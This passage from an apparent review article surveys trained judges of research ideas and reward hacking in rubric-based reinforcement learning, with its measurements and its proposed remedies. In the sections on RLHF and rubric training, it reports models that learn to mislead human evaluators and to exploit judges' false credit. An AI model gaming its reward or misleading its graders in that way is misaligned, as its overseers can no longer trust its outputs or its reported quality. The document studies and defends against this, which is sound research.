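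Wen and colleagues also checked whether the trained system relied on surface features. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing method's description hardly changed its accuracy, and it did about as well when the older method won as when the newer one did, though it slightly favoured longer descriptions. A language model then suggested hundreds of other features that might sway the system, such as more advanced mathematics, and the researchers kept 289 of them. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of the pairs in which the winner had more of the feature and 68.5% of the others. Some of these features, such as being tailored to the task, may help a method work, so not all of this gap counts against the system.

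The most realistic test used ideas from unpublished projects, which no journal or conference had filtered. The system judged 33 pairs, each comparing a new method with its baseline, and got 21 right (63.6%). With so few pairs, the standard error is about eight points.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found that a much smaller model can learn a similar task. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark, and trained Qwen3-8B to pick the idea that scored higher. Under the same rule about order, it was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

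The trained model was right on 71% of the pairs with close scores and about 85% of those with larger gaps. GPT-5 was right on 62% of the close pairs but only 56% of the 91 pairs with the largest gaps, where a correct choice gains the most. Using GPT-5 to choose between ideas would therefore gain less than you would expect from its average accuracy.

This test required less foresight than Wen and colleagues' test. The test methods came from the same years as the training methods, and from leaderboards that also appeared in training, so the model had already been trained on examples of what tended to do well on them. On 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the best trained model scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The trained models did better on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, where the best one reached 67.5%. That is well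 above GPT-4.1's score before it was trained on pairs of that kind, but below the 77% it reached afterward.

### Citations

Citations provide labels on a much larger scale. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs from papers published through 2024. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. Their model, Scientific Judge, reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. They trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

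The best version, based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scored 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model without this training, scored 81.6%. The difference is within sampling error. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5% to 83.5%) and worse in maths and physics. Memory may have helped GPT-5.4, because the test papers came from the same period as the training papers, and GPT-5.4's own training data could have included signs of how they were received.

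Scientific Judge did not need to have seen the papers before. It scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period, compared with 71.7% for the same model before training. But these papers had little time to collect citations, so this test measures early attention more than lasting influence.

A judge trained on citations could simply learn which subjects are in fashion. Matching papers by field only partly prevents this, because subjects within a field also differ in popularity. Scientific Judge, for example, correctly picked a paper on an optimisation method over one on generating training data. Its stated reason was that optimisation algorithms stay relevant for longer, while methods for producing data change frequently. That reasoning would favour a poor paper on optimisation just as much as a good one.

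Tong and colleagues tested this explanation on 245 pairs of papers with closely matched topics and 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same professor and published in the same quarter and subfield. On these two sets, training raised the accuracy of the 4- and 30-billion-parameter models by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, compared with 19.2 and 13.0 points on the main test. Topic and reputation therefore probably explain some, but not all, of what the judge learned.

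The judge also picked the paper with the higher review scores at the ICLR conference 88.5% of the time, and the paper with more online attention 86.3% of the time. These results suggest that it learned something about quality and also learned what catches people's interest. In both tests it read abstracts of finished papers, which often state the results, so it might do worse on proposals.

Tong and colleagues then used a 4-billion-parameter version of the judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea, with win rates as the reward. In a majority vote of three general models, the trained 30-billion-parameter model's idea beat the original model's 81.5% of the time. When an untrained 4-billion-parameter judge supplied the rewards, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on learning from citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, so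 it is unknown whether they would work or attract citations.

### Journal decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on where a paper appeared and whom its authors know. They instead trained judges on which journal accepted the paper, which is known earlier. Experts helped them sort journals in eight social sciences into four tiers. They reduced each article to a short pitch of its research question and theoretical framing, without the methods or results, and the judge had to name the journal's tier.

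The test in management used 120 pitches. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on about 4,500 examples put 59.2% of them in the right tier, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The majority vote of 48 journal editors and editorial board members was right on 41.6% of the pitches where the vote wasn't tied. Eleven general-purpose models averaged 31.1%.

The general models did badly largely because they used only part of the scale. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. When Gong and colleagues had three of the models compare two pitches, the models picked the one from the higher-tier journal 74% to 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 already scored 76.0% before training and reached 84.3% after. The general models would therefore be much more useful for best-of-N selection than the 31.1% suggests.

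The trained judges may also have learned to recognise what kind of work each journal publishes, which is not the same as merit. The best judge's accuracy ranged from 85.5% in psychology to 55.0% in public administration, and judges trained on management averaged only 32% to 38% in the other fields. Gong and colleagues argue that surface cues cannot explain the results, because untrained models read the same pitches and scored near chance. But untrained models have not seen which subjects go with which tier, and the training examples show this. Gong and colleagues treat the tier as a proxy for quality, and warn that their judges may inherit the journals' bias towards incremental work.

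The trained judges' confidence indicated how likely they were to be right, unlike that of the general model tested on this. On the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, they were right 94.6% of the time across the eight fields. An editor could therefore leave the clear cases to such a judge and read the rest.

### Judges trained on outcomes and general models

The table compares judges trained on outcomes with the same models before training and with the best general model in each test.

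| Test | Trained judge | Same model before training | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule and colleagues, NLP benchmarks | 77.1% | 20.1% | 61.1% |
| Mule and colleagues, other fields | 49.1% | 12.6% | 46.0% |
| Tong and colleagues, citations | 82.7% | 69.7% | 81.6% |
| Gong and colleagues, pairs of pitches | 84.3% | 76.0% | 78.7% |
| Gong and colleagues, four tiers | 59.2% | about 25% | 38.8% |

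Some of what models learn in training is how to do the task, such as giving the same verdict in both orders or using all four tiers. The models with the lowest scores in the table often changed their verdicts when the order changed. Strong general models are more consistent, which is one reason their scores are closer to those of the trained judges.

Much of the remaining advantage seems specific to the outcomes used in training. Similarly, the judge trained on Reddit votes scored near chance on most other collections of writing. Scientific Judge transferred better, perhaps because it had far more training data. A version trained only on computer science papers improved in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%.

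Having a judge write out its reasoning did not always help it learn. On Wen and colleagues' pairs, GPT-4.1 reached only 48% when they trained it to reason before answering, and reinforcement learning with written reasoning reached 40.3% on the management tiers. This may be because some patterns in past outcomes are hard to put into words. Yet Scientific Judge learned well while reasoning, and Mule and colleagues' best models scored only four to six points lower when they reasoned. Some of the reasons were unsound, as when one of those models justified its choices by calling an idea "more recent" although the descriptions had no dates.

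As with the story benchmarks, these accuracy figures do not show how well a judge would choose among one generator's ideas.

### Ratings before and after execution

Past papers cannot show how a model's new ideas would turn out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas assigned at random within their preferred topics. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher spent about 103 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, without changing the central method. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. Other reviewers had scored the same ideas before anyone tried them. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

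| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before execution but lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores did, but with only 43 projects, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance. Across individual ideas, scores before and after execution were mostly weakly correlated. For the model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

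Before execution, many reviewers assumed an idea would work when they scored it. Afterwards they could see whether it did, and they also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and weak measures of success. Feasibility mattered less. Six of the model's ideas required human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. Excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

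These results weaken the case for using expert opinion of proposals as a reference standard. A judge that matched the first reviewers perfectly would have favoured the model's ideas, which turned out no better and perhaps worse. But carrying out the ideas didn't remove opinion from the measurement, because reviewers still scored the papers, and each idea's score depended on how one researcher implemented it. All of the ideas also concerned ways of prompting language models, which take unusually few resources to test.

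### Ranking experiments and then running all of them

*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) came closer to measuring the checking advantage. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent NLP papers. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments that might show whether a research direction deserved further work. It gave each experiment a hypothesis and a threshold for a chosen statistic, forecast the probability of passing that threshold, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Each model worked on every paper twice, once as a single agent and once as a team of two proposers, a critic and a lead. One agent's provider refused its requests on one paper, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

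Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, with at most 45 minutes on a machine with one graphics processor. All but three produced a result. Three model auditors decided whether each experiment was sound, rated its research value from 0 to 3 and ranked the five in each set. Two models also searched for earlier work that had answered each experiment's question. By these standards, 194 of the 415 experiments were sound, valuable and new. Teams produced 0.71 more such experiments per set of five than single agents did, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 1.52.

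The design meets nearly every requirement in the definition of a checking advantage. One generator writes five candidates for the same prompt, the same model picks its favourite, and the experiments it would have rejected are run too. In ordinary research those experiments are never run, so nobody learns whether the choice was good. The main omission is how much more valuable the model's first choice was than the average of the five. Kanke instead reports how often that choice was the auditors' favourite.

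The first choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of the sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But it was the favourite only 3 percentage points more often than the experiment the model had written first (95% confidence interval −8 to 15), so ranking the experiments could have helped noticeably or made the choice worse. The first choice was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

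In 47% of the sets, the model's first choice was the experiment it had written first, compared with 20% expected if order made no difference. Models tended to write obvious experiments first, with the first experiment matching a list of obvious follow-ups in 61% of the sets and the fifth in 35%. The auditors also preferred obvious experiments, so some of the 38% may come from a shared preference for predictable work. Or a model may do much of its judging before it writes, by starting with its best idea. Either way, a developer could have done about as well by running the first experiment the model wrote as by running its first choice.

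Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 for forecasts that used only the pass rate on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the paper and the five proposals. The agents scored 0.006 better, with an interval that included zero, so their work on the literature and code gave their forecasts no measurable advantage.

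A good forecast also doesn't show that an experiment is worth running, because each model chose its own threshold for passing. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set strict tests, and 25% of their sound experiments passed, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. On one paper, four sets tested the same hypothesis, and reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three sets used a threshold of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth used 8 and failed. Half of all sound experiments that failed their test still gave informative evidence.

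All of the labels came from models, so a shared bias could affect the result. Kanke tested the auditors by planting defects in copies of ten experiments. By majority vote, the auditors caught the defects in eight copies and raised no false alarms on the originals. They agreed moderately on research value, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.69, but the two models that checked novelty agreed poorly, at 0.27. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models being tested. The auditors rated the experiments after seeing the results and favoured those that had passed, mostly because the evidence was clearer. Human researchers might have preferred different ones.

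### Letting the judge decide what runs

Kanke's agents knew that every experiment would run, so their rankings had no consequences. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), the judge's choice determined what ran. An agent had 24 hours on one graphics processor to get the best score it could on a machine learning task. At each step, Qwen3.6-27B wrote 15 candidate programs. The same model, with access to the code and scores of earlier attempts, then compared the candidates in a knockout tournament to choose which one to run.

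Foster and colleagues also measured how far the chosen program's score exceeded the average of its batch. This difference is the checking advantage for the score the agent was trying to raise. It was about zero when programs were chosen at random and clearly positive when the judge chose them. Runs with a larger advantage tended to finish with better scores (correlation 0.55).

Across 20 tasks, the average final score was 0.684 with random selection and 0.711 with the judge, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. A version of the judge that first ran short pilot experiments reached 0.729, although the pilots used some of the 24 hours. Running every candidate and keeping the best, without counting the extra time, gave 0.748. The judge therefore achieved about 42% of the possible improvement over random selection by reading alone, and 70% with pilots. The evidence for an improvement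 is fairly weak, because a run with either judge beat a run without one about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals barely excluded 50%.

Pilot experiments made a larger difference in tests on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the more promising program 65% to 67% of the time by reading. GPT-5 reached 78.5% with five minutes of experiments and 84.0% with four hours. The pairs were easier to judge because they excluded near-ties. The judges also had more information than someone reading a research proposal, because they could inspect finished code and compare it with programs whose scores they knew.

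An agent that sees each result before choosing the next experiment depends less on judging well in advance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models in this situation on eight AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments within 40 hours of processor time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

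A model can do well on TasteVal by proposing better experiments, choosing better among them or learning more from the results, so the benchmark does not separate judging from producing. Opus 5.5 could beat the experts on it and still be poor at ranking a fixed list of proposals. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback, so the advantage may be smaller in research where a single experiment takes months.

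## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric

The judge in Foster and colleagues' experiment chose among finished programs, and its choices did not change how the generator wrote. When a model is trained on a judge's scores, each training step makes high-scoring answers more likely, including answers that score well only because the judge made a mistake. A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may therefore become less accurate as training continues.

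Suppose 50 of 100 ordinary answers meet a criterion. The judge credits those 50, but also credits four of the others because they contain a reassuring phrase, so its accuracy is 96%. If training then teaches the policy to put the phrase in every answer, and still only half the answers meet the criterion, the judge credits all 100 and its accuracy falls to 50%. The same judge is less accurate because the answers it misgrades have become more common. Adding the phrase may also be much easier to learn than meeting the criterion, which can take knowledge the policy doesn't have.

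An early experiment found this effect in human judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average. The correlation between this reward and one person's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

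People then judged the models' outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were correct about as often as before. In one version of the question-answering task, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The question-answering models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people thought of. The people judging had little time, and more careful judges might have caught more of the mistakes.

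### Credit that a stronger judge would refuse

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem with rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts, rewarding each answer by the weighted share of criteria it met. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as its judge, as Gunjal and colleagues had, and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

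When the judge's score rises, the policy may have improved or may have found more ways to fool the judge. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts every 25 steps. They call a criterion newly credited if the judge marks it as met after marking it as unmet at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

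If one panel model accepts the credit, it does not count as exploitation, so the measure is conservative.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the credit the medical policy was gaining was credit that no panel model would have given. The weak judge's score kept climbing while the panel's levelled off, so the judge was increasingly overrating the policy. The share of false credit also rises when real gains run out, since false credit then makes up more of the total. In repeat medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

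Training with the weak judge improved the medical policy at first. Its HealthBench score, graded by a different model, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. The weak judge thus had a checking advantage at first, but training exhausted it and then reversed some of the gain.

### How judges give false credit

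A model sorted the 53,447 false credits from the four runs into three types. One of the study's criteria can illustrate them. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

- **Part of the criterion (36.0%).** The judge would make this mistake if the answer compared plasma with red cells but never mentioned dilution.
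- **An unstated claim (34.6%).** The answer might say only that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge would assume that it meant the rest.
- **A loose match (29.4%).** The answer might say that blood volume increases, which is the right topic but a different claim.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same. The instructions already told both judges to mark a criterion as unmet if any part of it was missing, so clearer instructions may not help much. Peng and colleagues also saw judges give full credit for partial answers, in tests with much stronger models.

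The panel is not a perfect reference either. On criteria marked by medical and science experts, its members had a macro F1 of 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100, within the range of agreement between human graders. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, scored just over 80 in both fields, so these results are no reason to trust the panel more. The panel rejects 15% to 21% of the judge's new credit, but experts might sometimes agree with the judge in those cases.

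GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Judges that differed by only four to six points on ordinary answers therefore differed greatly in how much the trained policies exploited them. The experts labeled answers by GPT-4 models, not by the trained policies, so nobody has checked the panel against people on the kind of answer that fooled the weak judge.

### A signal for when to stop

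A judge that the policy has learned to fool gives no sign that training should stop. Goel and colleagues relied on a stronger model for that sign, but one is not always available. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that uses only the policy. They show the policy the rubric and let it write answers, then calculate how probable the same answers would be if it had not seen the rubric:

self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

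The gap starts below zero and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, the gap's movement correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the gap reached its best point within 100 steps of the panel's score reaching its own. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, even in runs where the panel's score had already begun to fall.

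The same tests show how much seeing the rubric helps the policy. Before any training, the panel scored the policy's medical answers 0.75 when the policy could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The policy mostly lacked knowledge of the rubric's criteria.

This measure can't reveal that the rubric is incomplete, because it compares the policy with a version of itself that is trying to satisfy the same rubric. In the runs with the strong judge, the measure kept improving to the end, even though the answers were getting worse in other ways.

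### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

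| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. A model sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding something, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

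Such a rubric favours padding. Suppose it has ten criteria worth one point each. Nine name facts to include, and the tenth requires that the answer contain no false statements. If an answer has no errors so far, adding a paragraph that supplies one more of the listed facts but has a 50% chance of introducing an error raises the score by half a point on average. After the first error, further errors don't lower the score. Rubric writers can easily create this imbalance, because they can list what a good answer should contain but not every way an answer could go wrong.

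The trained model's individual claims did not clearly become less reliable. As answers to a given prompt met more of the inclusion criteria, they contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). Longer answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims. The correct claims around an error don't help a patient who acts on it, but making the answers shorter may be enough to fix the problem.

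The comparison without a rubric somewhat favoured concise, accurate answers. The judges had instructions to consider conciseness as one of five qualities, to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The rubrics favoured coverage, so some disagreement between the two methods was inevitable. A reader who wanted a thorough reference answer might not share the panel's preference for the untrained model.

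The effect was weaker on HealthBench prompts and in science. On HealthBench prompts, the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points, and the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in about 57% of the cases where both methods produced a winner. Avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics, although the policy did not train on them. In science, GPT-5.4 rated the model 0.31 points lower overall after training with the strong judge.

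The experts in Goel and colleagues' study saw a similar trade-off in research plans, but still preferred the trained model's plans overall. One difference is that Goel and colleagues penalized overlong plans, which limited padding. Training on rubrics therefore doesn't inevitably cause the decline in overall quality that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

It is also unclear how far people would agree with the panel about these medical answers, because no human readers compared them. The rubrics' imbalance is correlated with the decline, but may not have caused it. Training again with more weight on avoidance criteria would test this directly, but Mahmoud and colleagues leave that to later work. They also trained only once in each setting, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

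### Reducing the judge's mistakes

Researchers have proposed several remedies, some for the judge's mistakes and others for gaps in the rubric. The main results for these remedies come from stronger model judges, answer keys, reference texts and program tests, not from people comparing answers before and after training. These measures vary in how independent they are of the training judge.

The most direct way to stop a judge from giving false credit is to leave fewer decisions to it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RLR³, a method used at Huawei that does this for questions about images. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time shown on a clock, a model only copies the relevant value out of the response, without access to the correct one. A fixed rule then compares the two values. A model judge handles the remaining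 criteria. The reward is zero if the response fails any essential criterion, so a good explanation cannot make up for a wrong answer, whereas it could with the acidosis rubric.

To test the method, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 bad responses, including 250 designed to deceive the judge. The method gave false credit on 18.0% of the criteria for the deceptive responses, compared with 21.2% when a model did the checking instead of a rule. Letting the copying model see the correct value raised the rate to 22.4%. On ordinary responses, all the versions were about equally accurate (94.6% to 95.3%), with the version without rules slightly ahead, so a developer who tested only on those would have had no reason to choose the safer version.

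On 15 image benchmarks, most of them with definite answers, policies trained this way averaged 77.7% to 78.2%, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% for policies rewarded only for a correct final answer. Rules could check about 61% of the criteria in these tasks, but far fewer in a rubric for fiction, where they can check the word count but not whether a character is believable.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the judge's mistakes harder to exploit without changing the judge. At each training step, the method removed a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria from the reward. All the answers to a prompt were scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remained comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only on steps that include that criterion.

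Randomly dropping rubric criteria doesn't change, on average, which answers score above their group, but it adds noise. For the same total lead, the noise is greater when the lead comes from one criterion than when it is spread across several. Suppose one answer leads the group average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first and 1 point for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvements than from a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than a proven explanation of their results.

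In one experiment, Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their answers to other benchmarks every 20 steps. Without dropout, Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising in medicine. The table gives Claude's scores.

| | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
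|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the policy trained with dropout lost 16 points between its peak and step 600. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have given better answers than continuing to train with dropout, so dropout is most useful to someone who can't tell when the peak has passed. Dropout also left most of the false credit in place. In medicine, the criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted but Claude rejected made up 37.2% of all criteria with dropout and 40.4% without it.

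Rubrics often state the same requirement twice in different words, so dropping one version leaves the requirement in place. When Yang and colleagues dropped such criteria together, Claude's scores rose by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did slightly worse than using the full rubric (27.0% in medicine). Nearly every setting was run only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Dropout also doesn't add criteria missing from the rubric. Rubric Curriculum RL also changes the criteria used during training, but it does so by adding one from a fixed list every 100 steps.

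### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when the policy begins to exploit the judge, which makes warning systems hard to test. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) address this problem by planting a known bias in a test setting called CHERRL. One judge scores the answer by the rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as praising itself. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the score without the bonus.

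Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues found that the model began exploiting a feature sooner when that feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. Certain words and a warm tone were about equally common in both, and the model exploited them within about 120 steps. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it. This suggests that surface features that tend to accompany quality are exploited first, because training on real quality also makes them more common.

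Training with a planted bias could leave a model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8% before training, 47.4% after training without a planted bias, and 36.1% after training with a bonus for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues then built a detector, an agent that compares answers from early and late in training, looks for a pattern that has become more common, and estimates when it began. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. General coding agents given the same records were off by an average of at least 33 steps, and monitors that read each step in isolation missed three of the six cases. Because exploitation occurred in all six runs, this comparison doesn't measure false alarms. The developer must still fix the reward after the detector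 finds a problem. A single planted feature is also probably easier to find than the mixture of biases in a real judge.

### Adding criteria during training

Even a more accurate judge cannot penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. To find such a gap, you need a bad answer that scores well, and a model in training produces these constantly. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, used these answers to extend human-written rubrics. At each training step, a separate model, o3-mini, compared eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. It described differences that the rubric did not cover and turned them into new criteria.

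One example is a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives credit for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say so and get full marks, although one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. A rubric writer would notice that the rubric should discourage such remarks only by comparing the answers. Some of the new criteria, such as one against listing too many things, did address padding.

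Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to fill the gaps. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. Training then moves the policy in a somewhat wrong direction, and the size of the error has a limit:

error in the direction of training ≤ typical size of the policy's gradient × total weight of the missing criteria

The gradient describes how the policy's probabilities change with its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit, but this result assumes that the new criterion is a true one with the right weight. A model that invents an irrelevant criterion introduces another error.

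Their results on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares answers to general requests, also show how much of the benefit of rubric training can come from longer answers. The table gives win rates for Qwen2.5-7B before and after correcting for answer length.

| | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same rubrics with criteria added during training | 55.0% | 30.4% |

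Training on the human rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, but none of that gain remained after the correction. Adding criteria during training raised it by another 8.6 points, of which 2.4 remained after the correction. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubrics encourage longer answers, and it suggests that the added criteria reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The score on GPQA-Diamond, the science test with an answer key, rose less, from 36.2% to 38.1%, or about four questions.

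*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. Before training, a model uses search results to write an initial set of criteria for each question. During training, the model reads all the agent's answers and the sources the agent found, then adds positive criteria for useful discoveries and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate. The procedure discards new criteria on which all the answers score the same and keeps those that separate the answers best.

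Shao and colleagues describe this method as a way to create a generation-verification gap. No single answer draws on all the sources found in the group's searches, so whoever writes the criteria knows more than the policy did when it wrote any one answer. The method addresses missing criteria and gives the judge facts to check against. But it keeps the criteria that best separate answers, which resembles the reweighting that did badly in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Regularly replacing the criteria may reduce that risk, because the policy then has less time to benefit from a trick.

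The agent, which has 8 billion parameters, averaged 53.9 on four benchmarks after learning to imitate a stronger model. Reinforcement learning raised its average to 65.6, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research. People wrote or approved the benchmarks' rubrics, but models apply them. The 11.7-point gain also reflects the initial criteria and separate rewards for searching and citing, so it does not show how much revising the criteria contributed.

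### Searching for the worst fault

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list of requirements with a second model, called a critic, trained to name the one requirement an answer is most likely to fail. An outside check, such as running the program or looking up the fact, then shows whether the critic is right. If the answer fails, the critic gets the reward; otherwise, the model that wrote the answer gets it. An answer meets every requirement if it meets the one where it is weakest, so a single well-chosen check can replace hundreds.

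Training with a critic also reduces the incentive to pad. Under a weighted sum, a new paragraph can gain more reward for its facts than it loses for an error. With a critic, the generator can lose its whole reward if the critic finds one error, and every extra claim increases that risk.

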